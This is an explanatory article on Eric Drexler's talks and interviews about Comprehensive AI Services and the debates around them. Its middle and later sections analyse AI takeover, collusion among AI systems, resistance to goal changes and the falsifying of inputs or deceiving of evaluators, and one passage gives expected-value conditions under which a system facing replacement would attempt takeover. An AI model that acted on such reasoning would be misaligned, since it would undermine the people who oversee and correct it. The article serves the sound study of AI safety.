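# Eric Drexler's talks and interviews on Comprehensive AI Services

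## The view Drexler opposed and the occasions on which he spoke

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could surpass people at every kind of task without any single machine that has goals of its own. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that carry out tasks for users, including the task of developing new services. K. Eric Drexler developed the model at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. FHI published his technical report on it in 2019. He also argued for the model in person to AI laboratories, conference audiences and podcast hosts, both before and after the report appeared.

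Drexler, born in 1955, first became famous for nanotechnology. His books *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992) argue that arrays of nanoscale devices could one day build products with atomic precision by guiding reactive molecules into place. According to *About the Author*, he is now a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, where he studies the geopolitical implications of advanced AI. His interest in AI long predates the report. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, chaired his doctoral committee. The two discussed AI safety around 1990, and Minsky told him to write up his ideas. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) at the EA Global conference in London, Drexler admitted to "decades of procrastination on something important". He also joked about the Overton window, the range of ideas that a community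 will discuss seriously at a given time. For years, he said, he could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and now it was the other way round.

### The agent picture of superintelligence

Drexler argued against the picture of a superintelligence as a rational agent that has a goal and takes whatever actions best serve it. Decision theory formalizes this picture with a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action a, the agent estimates the probability P(o | a) of each outcome o. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes. The agent gives no weight to anything people value that U leaves out.

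Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained the reasons for alarm in the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*. He was describing how various researchers think and did not present all of it as his own view. One premise is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that we can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence. Another is that the most intelligent beings will, by default, decide what happens, so humans stay in control only if they arrange for it very precisely. A utility maximiser also has a reason to protect its utility function from change. Shah gave the example of a person whose only aim is to fetch coffee. That person would refuse to be turned into someone who wants to fetch tea, because then nobody would fetch the coffee.

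Mistakes in the goal make the problem worse. Shah imagined a stock-trading system whose goal is to maximize the number in a bank account. Once it understands its own situation, it might alter the number directly, or feed itself false news that makes the profits look enormous. The designers assumed that the inputs would be accurate, but a capable enough system can falsify them. Self-improvement adds another difficulty because each version of the agent has to build a smarter successor that still pursues the original goal.

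Drexler traced this view to a time when people speculating about advanced AI had hardly any AI to look at, so they started from human beings acting in the world and abstracted heavily. Drexler's report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), makes the same point in its abstract, which describes the rational agent as originally an idealised model of human decision makers. In London he summed up the result as a story in which "The AI" gets to decide the future of the universe, so "it had better understand what we want". He complained that the discussion then goes off into deep philosophy. He thought the story deserved some worry but took up far too much of people's idea of future AI.

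Not everyone in the field held this picture in 2018. Shah's overview covers much research that does not depend on it, such as work at OpenAI on making learning systems more robust. The question was also open among specialists. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019), the programme of a Future of Life Institute gathering in Puerto Rico, lists Drexler's presentation of CAIS and, on the same day, a debate on whether future AI systems will optimise a single long-term goal. Drexler's criticism applies best to the older theoretical writing on superintelligence and to the ways of talking that came from it.

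### Services, agents and AGI

Drexler proposed starting from AI as it exists. AI systems come out of research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development consists of fairly narrow technical tasks, which AI can increasingly take over, so the whole technology base improves faster and faster. The range of AI services widens until it approaches every task people can do, and more, at a superhuman level.

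Drexler uses *service* to mean the performance of a task that someone supposedly wants done, within bounded time and resources. The result need not be good. He reminded the London audience that services include ones you don't want, such as addictive and adversarial services. Controlling weapons in battle also counts as a service.

Drexler conceded that nobody has a sharp definition of *agent*. His working test was whether a system is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some kind of planning, and interacts with the world. A self-driving car passes that test, so an agent can be a service. CAIS contains many agents, but they are products of the technology and none is central to it. Because the test is a matter of judgement and degree, two people could disagree about whether the same set of cooperating services had become an agent. This makes the claim that CAIS needs no central agent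 harder to check than it sounds.

Drexler avoided the term *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) because, he said, people who use it mean an AGI agent. In his account, "comprehensive" has the role that "general" has in AGI, because a set of services that can produce any new service on request is already a general kind of artificial intelligence. When a listener asked what he meant by "asymptotically" comprehensive, Drexler said he was probably abusing the term and would be glad of a better one. He meant a continuing increase in scope and skill, with no fixed limit.

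### The record of his appearances

The London talk is the best evidence of how he argued aloud, because the conference organisers published a lightly edited transcript. It contains slips. The phrase "definitions of good from the 1960s" must refer to I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote about "ultraintelligent" machines in that decade, and another sentence describes face recognition as turning speech into written words. The transcript is reliable for the course of an argument, but less reliable for any single technical phrase. Drexler gave a second talk at the same conference, about futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present.

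Drexler told the audience that his talk closely followed ones he had given at OpenAI, at DeepMind, at FHI and to the Bay Area Rationalists, a California community with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Most of what is known about those sessions comes from him. He recalled that when he spoke at DeepMind the previous autumn, its co-founder Shane Legg remarked on the common assumption of "superintelligence without common sense". Because the remark supports Drexler's case and Drexler himself reported it, it is weaker evidence of Legg's opinion than a statement from Legg would be.

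Drexler had a fifteen-minute slot at the Puerto Rico workshop on 3 January 2019 for his talk "The comprehensive AI services framework". It was in a session on human-in-the-loop approaches to safety, after talks on aligning agents, training AI through debate, and robots that learn what a person wants. Gronlund lists slides for Drexler's talk and notes that there are no videos from the workshop. The slides can show which claims he chose to present, but not how he qualified them or how anyone responded. Three days later, he sat on a panel about research priorities in AGI safety at the larger conference that followed, and there is a video of that panel.

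The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, hosted a salon with him, Robin Hanson and Mark S. Miller on 17 May 2019. Hanson is an economist who has written about societies of emulated human minds. Miller designs secure programming languages, and some thirty years earlier he and Drexler had written the "Agoric Papers", on computing organised as a market. The organisers' invitation described all three as offering alternatives to a "singleton", meaning one generally intelligent system that people would have to align with human values. Their approaches shared a multipolar future, in which many artificial and human actors live side by side. The setting was sympathetic to Drexler because none of the speakers was there to defend the agent picture, though the organisers promised conflicts as well as parallels between the three approaches. Foresight published two recordings, *Decentralized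 Approaches to AI Presentations* and *Decentralized Approaches to AI Panel*. Allison Duettmann of Foresight led the panel discussion.

Podcasts gave him more time with a single questioner. Jeff Ding, who writes a newsletter on AI in China, interviewed him for the ChinAI podcast's *Reframing Superintelligence with Eric Drexler* (2019), which included a segment of about eleven minutes called "Debate the Guest". In September 2022 he appeared on *Utility + Function*, the podcast of Matthew Putman, chief executive of the technology company Nanotronics. By then Drexler was also directing a software project meant to let users picture different futures for advanced systems. Putman's episode description presents CAIS as a way to build broad AI systems from many narrower components. The description is a guide to the topics discussed, but the wording is Putman's. It calls CAIS "decentralized", which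 may be a stronger claim than Drexler would make.

Two other podcasts discussed CAIS without Drexler, in episodes that are easy to mistake for interviews with him but are evidence of how other people understood him. The AI Alignment Podcast released Shah's conversation with its host, Lucas Perry, in two episodes, the first on 11 April 2019 and the second two weeks later. In the first, Shah called CAIS a general worldview for predicting how AI will develop, and said that researchers who believed it would probably change what they work on. The Future of Life Institute lists CAIS as the last of the research approaches in the second episode. Much later, the host of The Cognitive Revolution discussed CAIS with Beatrice Erkers in *My Positive Vision for the AI Future, from the Existential Hope Podcast*.

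Recollections of what Drexler said need the most careful reading. He met the AI Safety Reading Group but asked its members not to upload the recording, so this report has to rely on participants' memories of the meeting. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an online essay by someone familiar with his conversation, reports that he can seem "almost triggered" when people talk about "the AI" as though it were a unitary agent. That agrees with the London transcript, where he put the same phrase in quotation marks, but the emotion is the essayist's interpretation.

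The oldest document is about atomically precise manufacturing and has little to do with AI services. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) consists of the hosts' notes on the major points Drexler made to Nick Beckstead and Dario Amodei of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Amodei was then a scientific adviser there and later co-founded Anthropic. Drexler estimated that atomically precise manufacturing could cut the power needed for a given computation by a factor of roughly a million, which would greatly increase the computing resources available to AI. According to the notes, AI already had a technical research agenda for safety, while the manufacturing technology had none.

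Even so, Drexler's account of nanotechnology resembles his later argument about AI. He told his visitors that a nanofactory could be general-purpose if it contained many specialised subsystems, and that factory-style machinery has nothing to do with the popular fear of "grey goo", a swarm of self-replicating, organism-like machines. He protested that critics had attacked a "universal assembler" far more universal than anything he had proposed. Three years later he was again describing broad capability as a sum of specialised parts and objecting that people imagined a creature instead of an industry. Open Philanthropy records no comparison with AI on this point, so the resemblance shows a habit of thought but does not show when CAIS originated.

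| Date | Occasion and audience | Format | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2015 | Open Philanthropy staff | Conversation on nanotechnology | Hosts' notes |
| Before the London talks; DeepMind probably in autumn 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, Bay Area Rationalists | Short talks with discussion | Drexler's remarks in London |
| 2018 | EA Global London | Short talk, long question session | Edited transcript |
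| 2018 | EA Global London | Second talk, on widely preferred futures | Edited transcript |
| 3 January 2019 | Beneficial AGI workshop, AI safety researchers | Fifteen-minute talk | Slides |
| 6 January 2019 | Beneficial AGI conference, broader AI audience | Panel on research priorities | Video |
| 17 May 2019 | Foresight salon, ticketed public event | Presentations and panel | Two recordings |
| 24 October 2019 (release) | ChinAI podcast | Interview | Episode and description |
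| Undated | AI Safety Reading Group | Discussion | Participants' recollections |
| 23 September 2022 (release) | *Utility + Function* podcast | Interview | Episode and description |

### A short talk and a long discussion

In London, Drexler said he usually gave this presentation to smaller groups and built it around discussion. He kept as much of that format as a conference hall allowed. His prepared remarks take up about a quarter of the transcript and end with a list of topics he was ready to discuss. Twelve questions follow. He wanted people to leave knowing what others in the room were asking, and he warned them that he would often question the framing of what they asked before answering.

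He had designed the forthcoming report in a similar way. Its top level would be a list of plain declarative sentences, each leading to a longer, more detailed discussion, so that readers could go through the list and read further only where they objected.

This way of speaking suited an audience with objections ready, but it made the content of the talk depend partly on what people asked. Drexler listed predictive models of human concerns, meaning systems that forecast what people would think of an action, but explained them at length only because someone asked what CAIS meant for safety research. He also listed addictive services and the question of whether faster AI development would be better, but nobody asked about either, and the transcript has no more on them. Addiction came up a year later with Ding, whose ChinAI podcast description includes "supercharged addiction" among the under-explored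 risks that the services model brings forward.

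## General capability without one general system

### The argument from automated research

Drexler gave the same argument in London and, a few months later, at the Puerto Rico workshop. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, fitted it onto one slide as a series of questions with short answers. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. AI systems come from research and development.
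2. They perform tasks, which is to say that they provide services.
3. AI will become able to automate the tasks people do, and others besides.
4. Research and development consists of tasks, so AI can automate those too.
5. Automating AI research leads to recursive technology improvement, in which AI tools speed up the research that produces better AI tools.
6. This improvement leads to comprehensive AI services, including the service of developing new services.

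Few people in 2018 would have disputed where AI systems came from or that they performed tasks, so the argument depends mostly on the claim about automating research. Drexler thought it uncontroversial that AI could take over research tasks on the way to more advanced AI. This is easier to accept for writing training code or adjusting a model's settings than for deciding which idea deserves a year of a laboratory's effort. His argument did not require AI to make such decisions at the start, because he expected the change to be gradual. People's insights would be turned into working systems faster and with less labour, and eventually the process would need fewer and fewer of those insights.

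Unlike the self-improving agent of the older account, no part of this technology base has to rewrite itself or want to become smarter.

The last step explains why he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. If existing services can collect the data, choose a training method, and build and test the system, the hospital can get software with a skill that no AI had the week before. Services that could do this for any task would together have general capability, even if no single system did.

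This shows that general capability does not require a general agent, but not that nobody will build one or that services will get there first. Drexler did make that last claim, telling the London audience that services were the short path to superintelligence because developers would "pounce" on any advance in general learning and use it in their products and research. Anyone who later built a self-improving agent would be releasing it into a world that already had those advances. The abstract of Drexler's report goes further and describes self-modifying agents as losing their usefulness even as they become easier to build.

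### The comparison in the 2019 slides

For the workshop Drexler set the two models side by side. His table has nine rows, given here with the wording slightly expanded.

| Characteristic | Models with an AGI agent | Models with AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Typical form | Separate AI agents | Services linked in a network |
| How the system evaluates actions | One global utility function | An objective for each task |
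| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Finishing the task |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | More effectiveness and focus |
| Recursive improvement | An agent improves itself | Automated AI research and development |
| Threshold for takeoff | What the agent can do | What the technology can do |
| Course of takeoff | Autonomous and abrupt | Managed, though possibly swift |
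| Developers' experience | New, with no precedent | Extensive, gained step by step |
| Autonomous AGI | Uniquely valuable | Needlessly risky |

Takeoff is the stage at which AI starts improving so quickly that it far surpasses human ability. For a self-improving agent, takeoff starts when it can design a better version of itself, which then does the same. The change could be sudden and could happen inside one machine before its makers understood it. In the services model, takeoff starts when tools can do enough of the work of AI research. By then, developers have used earlier versions of those tools for years, and they test each new product before adopting it.

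The word "swift" in Drexler's table matters because readers easily mistake CAIS for a prediction of gradual change. The word "managed" is harder to justify. In London, Drexler said that human insights would eventually become less necessary. People who contribute little to a fast process may be unable to manage it, and the slides give no argument on this point.

Drexler also wrote both columns himself. Many researchers who worried about agents in 2019 would have rejected the idea that an autonomous AGI is uniquely valuable, because they feared someone would build one whether or not it was worth the risk.

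### Learning and competence

Drexler argued in London that part of the confusion about superintelligence comes from the word *intelligence*. I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Drexler's colleague at FHI, had defined a superintelligent system roughly as one that outperforms any person at any task, which is a definition of competence. But we call children intelligent because they can learn, even though they don't perform at a high level in anything. We call a senior expert intelligent for being able to solve difficult problems, and the expert could still solve them if someone switched off the learning capacity in their brain.

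Machine learning separates the ability to learn from the skills learned. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Afterwards, developers can fix the parameters and run the finished model. A learning algorithm could therefore be completely general while each system it produced had a limited set of skills. Drexler's slides list this separation among the features of AI development that could help with safety, because a system that has stopped learning keeps the same skills, so people can test it and expect it to behave the same way next month.

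The example of the expert has a limit that Drexler did not discuss. A doctor who could form no new memories might still diagnose a patient in an afternoon, but would do very badly at a year-long research project. Much valuable work requires learning along the way. Current language models do some of this with their parameters fixed, by picking up unfamiliar tasks from instructions and examples in their input. Training and use are still separate, but this no longer guarantees that a system stops acquiring skills once it is in use.

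A listener in London asked whether a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more useful or competitive than a system with only one of them, and whether that favoured agents. Drexler replied that "agents are great" and that the question was what kind and for what scope. He thought general learning algorithms were very plausible, including ones that choose or invent other algorithms for a particular task, but he objected to training one system on everything. Reinforcement learning improves a system by scoring its behaviour with a reward function. Drexler asked what reward function would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would call that one task. He saw these as separate tasks, each of which could be treated as a service.

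Language models have since weakened this argument a good deal. Developers first train such a model to predict the next fragment of text by minimising the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the fragment that came next and p is the probability the model assigned to it. A better grasp of chemistry lowers this number on chemistry textbooks, and a better grasp of Greek lowers it on Greek ones, so training on this single objective produces very broad competence. When developers go on to reinforcement learning, they can combine the rewards for n different tasks into a weighted sum, R = w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ, and train one model on all of them. Drexler was right that this does not turn chemistry and Greek into one task, because somebody still has to choose the tasks and the weights, but he was wrong to infer that training one system on all of them made no sense.

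Drexler also left the listener's question about competitiveness largely unanswered. He then described a service that learns a person's wishes, reads their gestures and carries out plans in the world for them. A user might find it hard to distinguish this service from the universally competent agent in the question.

### The examples he gave

Another listener asked for a concrete path from the technology of 2018 to superintelligent services. Drexler began with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program he called superintelligent in the narrow domain of Go, and systems that beat people at Atari video games. These illustrate superhuman skill arriving piece by piece, but neither helps build better AI.

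Drexler's next two examples concerned AI research. A few years earlier, specialists had designed each new neural network by hand. Researchers then used reinforcement learning to train systems that assemble networks from standard building blocks, and some of these networks outperformed the human designs. Drexler said that AI was now designing a core part of AI at a superhuman level, but added that this was "not revolutionizing the world".

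Drexler's other example was choosing hyperparameters, the settings people fix before training starts, such as the size of the step the algorithm takes at each adjustment. A senior person at DeepMind had told him that this would always need human judgement, and he answered, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind researchers then published a method that chose hyperparameters better than people did. Drexler is the only source for this story, and he named neither the person nor the paper.

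Both examples support the claim that AI can automate some parts of AI research, but these are the easiest parts to automate. People had already decided what counted as a building block or a setting, and a computer could score every candidate by training it and measuring the result. Much of research can't be scored this way, so the examples show that automation has begun, but it is an extrapolation to say that AI can automate research as a whole.

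Drexler also said that CAIS was compatible with end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which one training process shapes a system's whole behaviour without people designing its internal parts. He regarded reinforcement learning as a way of producing systems that then provide a service. That answer works for a single service, but it leaves open how far the same training could extend before one system provided most services.

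### Leaves, rovers and the division of work

The AI Safety Reading Group, which meets online, compiled a list of questions for Drexler before its session with him, including one about his optimism about progress without theoretical breakthroughs. In a thread about the session, *AI Safety Reading Group*, a participant recalled him answering that AI would probably keep improving at particular tasks, but that a system good at counting the leaves on a tree would not be good at navigating a Mars rover, even if the same advanced learning algorithm had produced both. The participant could not identify any "crisp arguments" for this.

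The remembered answer could mean that a system trained only to count leaves will be unable to drive a rover, which nobody would dispute. The claim is interesting only if it means that developers will not find it worthwhile to train one system to do both. Drexler may have had an argument for that, but the recollection does not include one.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), published nine days after the Puerto Rico talk, the AI researcher Richard Ngo explained why developers might well prefer the single system. He had discussed CAIS with Drexler several times and had revised his summary of the model in response to Drexler's comments. Like Drexler, he expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. His general objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services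 are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that complex work divides neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and essays, and he revised it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He did not object to modules themselves, but he thought it would be uncompetitive to require people to specify, or even understand, what each one does. End-to-end training was already outperforming hand-designed structures on fairly simple tasks.

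He also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, it would be cheaper to build those faculties once, and cheaper still if the resulting system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Ngo wrote that such a service would be the kind of AGI that people usually worry about. Even if the services stayed separate, something would have to combine them for each new task, and that overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow long plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would propose building the overseer out of bounded services too, which returns the dispute to whether the divided version can compete.

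### The record to 2026

Later events supported Ngo's view on shared faculties. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an online essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, explains the economics. Its author had taken CAIS to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Instead, developers trained foundation models, which are large general models that they can adapt cheaply to many uses. In the essay's hypothetical example, automating one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the same ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion. Most of the spending comes before the first task is automated, and the other tasks can then be automated quickly.

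Although the numbers are invented, the pattern they illustrate is real. One model can now write software, translate, answer legal questions and plan a physics experiment. This is strong evidence against expecting separate competences, as Drexler's leaf-counting answer suggests we should. He admitted this in 2023, writing that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but that language models showed a single technology providing many different services. He added that general ability makes it easier to adapt a model to a focused role.

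In the discussion under the same essay, one commenter argued that AI had moved away from Drexler's picture and toward the unified agent. The commenter said that the copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, were identical, with the same memories and largely the same values, and that an update changed all of them at once. Drexler had described services that people could combine like the products of different businesses, but the commenter saw three big laboratories with three big models. The essay's author replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service. Its copies did not plot together toward long-term goals, and their values could vary with their instructions.

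Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described where such concentration could lead in a September 2025 interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. He imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three leading systems. In that scenario, about ten AI minds would decide almost everything, and their values would matter enormously.

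The existence of foundation models refutes the idea that each skill needs its own system, but it doesn't establish that copies of one model act as one agent. A million copies can work on a million unrelated jobs, much as graduates of one school can work for rival firms. The copies would share the model's flaws, however, and if they came to share a goal, they could probably cooperate more easily than systems from different makers.

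CAIS also doesn't depend much on how many companies are involved. Another commenter remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

Drexler reportedly answered another question at the reading group in a way that would avoid the objection altogether. He said that different processes become active for different tasks even within one neural network, and that we can regard those processes as different services. If that is enough to make them services, then every capable system is a collection of services, and CAIS no longer predicts anything about how AI will develop. Ngo had warned of this when he wrote that, on a loose enough definition, each lobe of the human brain would be a service. For the model to be informative, its services need to perform known tasks that people can identify and check.

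Drexler's argument about research has held up better. AI now does a growing share of the work at the laboratories that build it, and people adopt the results in the next generation of tools. This is much closer to his technology base than to a lone program rewriting its own code. But the automation has come largely from general-purpose models that write code and run experiments, whereas his London examples were specialised systems for designing networks and choosing settings. Developers also often divide a long job among many instances of a model, which resembles his network of services even when every instance has the same parameters.

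In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (end of 2025 or later), Drexler writes that AI has kept moving in the direction his framework anticipated. He points to compound systems, which join several models or other components, and to "agentic" workflows, which in his view organise work on tasks without giving any system goals of its own. He describes the state of the art as a pool of resources rather than a creature. He asks "where is the self?" in AI self-improvement, and argues that AI will speed up its own development without any breakthrough of that kind.

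The essay summarises twenty-seven earlier articles. Drexler discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, identified and condensed their central ideas, while he steered the revisions and edited the result. Readers discussing *How and why to read Drexler on AI* complained that it consisted mostly of vague metaphors and explained no mechanisms. The complaint is partly fair where the essay discusses the record. Its main outside evidence on compound systems is a February 2024 remark from Berkeley AI Research that such systems increasingly produce the best results. A compound system may consist of one general model called many times, so its success supports Drexler's view of how work is organised but does not answer the objection about separate competences. He does not repeat his 2023 admission in the essay.

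He states the distinction between learning and competence more cautiously than he did in London. He writes that developers today train a model and then deploy it with its parameters frozen, and that they can keep to this pattern "wherever it is useful". That makes the separation a choice, and a company can let a deployed system keep learning if it finds that more profitable.

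## Agents, goals and human control

### A translator with unlimited knowledge

Drexler considered a translation system the best example of superintelligence without agency. He described it to a London audience in 2018 as a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and returns another. Translators do better work when they understand the subject, so a very good system would know history, human motives and, for a chemistry book, chemistry. Drexler wanted it to know everything about the world. He still did not consider it an agent, because it only turned one text into another, again and again.

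The translator example shows that a system can have great knowledge and skill without having goals, but it does not show that systems of this form are harmless. A language model is also a function from text to text. If a programmer lets a computer run the commands the model writes and feeds the results back as new text, the combined system can plan and act in the world. It then passes Drexler's own test for an agent, although the function has not changed. The translator is safe because its developers trained it only to translate and because its output goes to a reader.

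Drexler later agreed, in a note to his essay on open agency (a way of dividing large jobs among AI systems), that a pure language model is not an agent. But he recognised that it can simulate characters that are agents, and that simulating them makes them real. Some of these characters had threatened people they saw as enemies, and others had talked of conquering the world.

### Bounded agents and military planning

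A listener in London pointed out that more general services need higher-level goals, and asked when such services become agents. Drexler answered that many services are already agents, ranging from self-driving cars to systems with far greater planning ability. The important point for him was that each had a bounded task.

Drexler deliberately chose a hard case, the use of AI in war. An armed force would want some systems that carry out tactics at machine speed and others that draw up superintelligent strategic plans. Many of these systems would be agents with bounded goals. At the top, however, the systems would offer leaders options, because leaders would not want to give up their power or have a machine guess their wishes. Strategy unfolds slowly enough for them to choose. They could ask for plans that balance damage to enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion in different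 ways.

The following notation, which is not Drexler's, shows how a bounded agent differs from a utility maximiser. A bounded agent considers only plans that finish by a deadline and picks the plan p with the highest V(p) − aR(p) − bS(p), whereas a utility maximiser maximises its utility U over every possible outcome. Here V is the value of completing the task, R is the resources used, S is the side effects, and a and b set the penalties. Seizing a power station to finish a translation would incur penalties far larger than the value of the translation. S is hard to specify because somebody has to decide what counts as a side effect and measure it, and a plan is not penalised for harm that the measurement misses.

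In the military example, leaders have a selfish reason to keep the final choice, so the argument applies even if they don't care about AI safety. In his 2019 report, Drexler extended the point to competition in general, which he thought gave little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. But a leader who chooses among five plans has no say over the options the system discarded before presenting them. The argument also assumes that leaders will have time to make strategic decisions. If tactical systems can decide a war in an hour, leaders may have to choose before they understand the options.

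### What a person wants done

Another listener asked whether the value-alignment problem still exists in the services model, since anyone training an agent to share our values must first specify them. Drexler said he was "not quite sure what value alignment means in that context". He instead posed a narrower question to the user, "What do you want to do?" The user sets a task with limited time and resources. The system should avoid plans that "stupidly cause damage", do by default what the user would presumably want, and be creative only within limits that rule out reshaping the world.

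This answer relies heavily on the predictive model of human concerns, which Drexler had described earlier in the session. Given a description of a situation or an action, the model predicts whether people would care about it and, if so, whether they would mostly approve, mostly disapprove or be sharply divided. He cited the AI researcher Stuart Russell's observation that machines can learn from reading as well as from experience, and added video and online conversations with many people at once as other sources. A planning system could consult the model before acting. He expected such models to appear anyway, because companies and political campaigns have their own reasons to predict what people want.

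Drexler was right about that. Language models can explain in detail why people would object to a plan, and in 2023 he wrote that they already provided models of human approval. This largely answers the fear that a powerful system would not understand what people care about. But the system will act on that understanding only if its planner consults the model, describes the plan honestly and accepts the answer. If the description leaves out a harm, the model's forecast of approval will be too favourable.

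Extensive search adds a problem that Drexler did not discuss. The more plans a planner considers, the more it selects for the approval model's mistakes. If it compares n equally good plans, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the plan with the highest predicted approval will, on average, look better than it is by about 3.2σ when n is a thousand and 4.9σ when n is a million. Drexler's safeguard was to have the system present options to the user before any important action, which helps if the user can spot what the model missed.

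### The takeover answer

Drexler himself raised the fear that an AI system would take over the world. Part of that task, he said, "is to overthrow the government of China". The system would have to succeed the first time, against surveillance and AI of unknown strength, because China would retaliate after any credible attempt. He argued that an intelligent system would not recommend this because it is very risky and unlikely to succeed. He thought takeover was worth worrying about, but he was more afraid of people misusing AI.

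The argument depends on how the system values the possible outcomes. Let W be the value it places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed attempt and N the value of not trying. An attempt has the higher expected value only if the chance of success exceeds (N − F)/(W − F). With W = 100, F = 0 and N = 90, the chance must be above 90%. A system with a bounded task, such as translating a document, is in a similar position because a takeover would do little to improve the translation. But if the system has lasting goals and expects its developers to replace it, N might be only 10, so any chance above 10% would be enough.

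Drexler's answer therefore relies on deterrence. It gives a system a reason not to attempt a takeover now, whatever its goals, but that reason disappears if the system gets so far ahead that foreign surveillance and defences no longer threaten it. Drexler assumed that other actors would have "a comparable level of technology" when he answered the next question, about takeover by a state. But his slides allow for a swift takeoff, in which a lead of a few months could mean a very large lead in capability. A system could also wait for such a lead, or gain power through the work people willingly give it.

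Cooperation among many systems would also improve the odds. In an online exchange, Drexler argued that adding AI actors makes collusion harder, just as potential defectors endanger large human conspiracies. He wrote that intentional diversity "can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment". If a thousand systems each have an independent 1% chance of exposing a plot, the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If they are copies of one model that all react identically, the chance that the plot stays hidden is 99%. His argument is strong for systems with different training, knowledge and roles, but much weaker for the large teams of identical models that developers now run.

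### The seven safety features

At the Puerto Rico workshop in January 2019, Drexler listed seven "safety-relevant affordances", meaning features of AI development that people can use to make AI safer:

1. One system optimises a second system to provide a particular service.
2. Optimisation acts as a constraint, because components perform known tasks.
3. Learning is separate from performance, which keeps skills stable.
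4. Systems compete, so people can compare them and choose.
5. Systems oppose each other, as attackers and defenders or as proposers and critics.
6. Developers match tasks to services in spaces whose meaning people can interpret.
7. Planners use predictive models of human concerns, approval and disapproval.

The first feature is that the builder is separate from the product. A system that designs translators need not be able to translate, and the translator, unlike a self-improving agent, does not help design its successor.

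Drexler saw optimisation for a narrow job as a constraint, whereas the older theory treats more optimisation as more power. Engineers who optimise a racing car remove the back seats, and developers who optimise a translator for speed and cost have a reason to remove whatever does not help it translate. The constraint depends on how well success is measured. If a system can score well by deceiving whoever measures its work, stronger optimisation favours deception.

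For the sixth feature, developers can use a machine learning technique to represent each task and service as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar tasks lie close together. To find a service for a task t, a program looks for the service s with the largest t · s/(|t||s|), which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. If people can tell that one region of the space contains medical imaging and another contains network intrusion, they can see what kind of work a service does without understanding its internal calculations.

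Drexler called the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the seven features are largely prescriptive. They are opportunities that a developer can ignore. In a section heading of his report, Drexler wrote that they "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling AGI.

### Gwern's objection

Even if developers can build everything Drexler described, customers may want something more independent. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues against "tool AI", meaning systems that only supply information while people approve and carry out every action. His economic argument is that if a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the system's overall speed. Customers also want results more than advice, since someone who asks for driving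 directions is trying to reach a destination.

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because the system can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to try next. He adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can decline to act, so its options include everything a tool can do, and the best choice from a larger set is at least as good as the best from a smaller one. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

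This proof measures success at a given goal, so it doesn't account for the value of a restriction when the goal is wrong. Many of the "actions" in the essay are also steps inside a computation, such as choosing which parts of a sentence to focus on, and Drexler could accept all of those in a translator.

The economic argument is more damaging to Drexler's case, as the history of chess shows. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, human players contributed a great deal for some years by choosing among the moves their programs suggested. From around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games. Drexler gives generals and other users the same job of choosing among a machine's suggestions. But chess has a clear winner, while a general's choice depends partly on what the country wants, which faster calculation cannot settle.

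The AI Safety Reading Group put Gwern's objection to Drexler. A participant later recalled that the questioner equated the distinction between tools and agents with the one between distributed and centralised systems. In this account, Drexler denied that they were the same, then discussed centralisation, which he did not consider particularly significant. The participant sensed a misunderstanding on both sides and did not think Drexler had addressed the question about tools and agents.

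His remarks in London suggest a possible reply: strategic choices are slow, so human judgement adds little time. That is true only while the rest of the work is slow too. A project might need 51 weeks of work and one week of deliberation. If AI cuts the work to one day, deliberation takes up seven of the remaining eight days, and a rival who skips it finishes eight times as fast.

### From services to open agency

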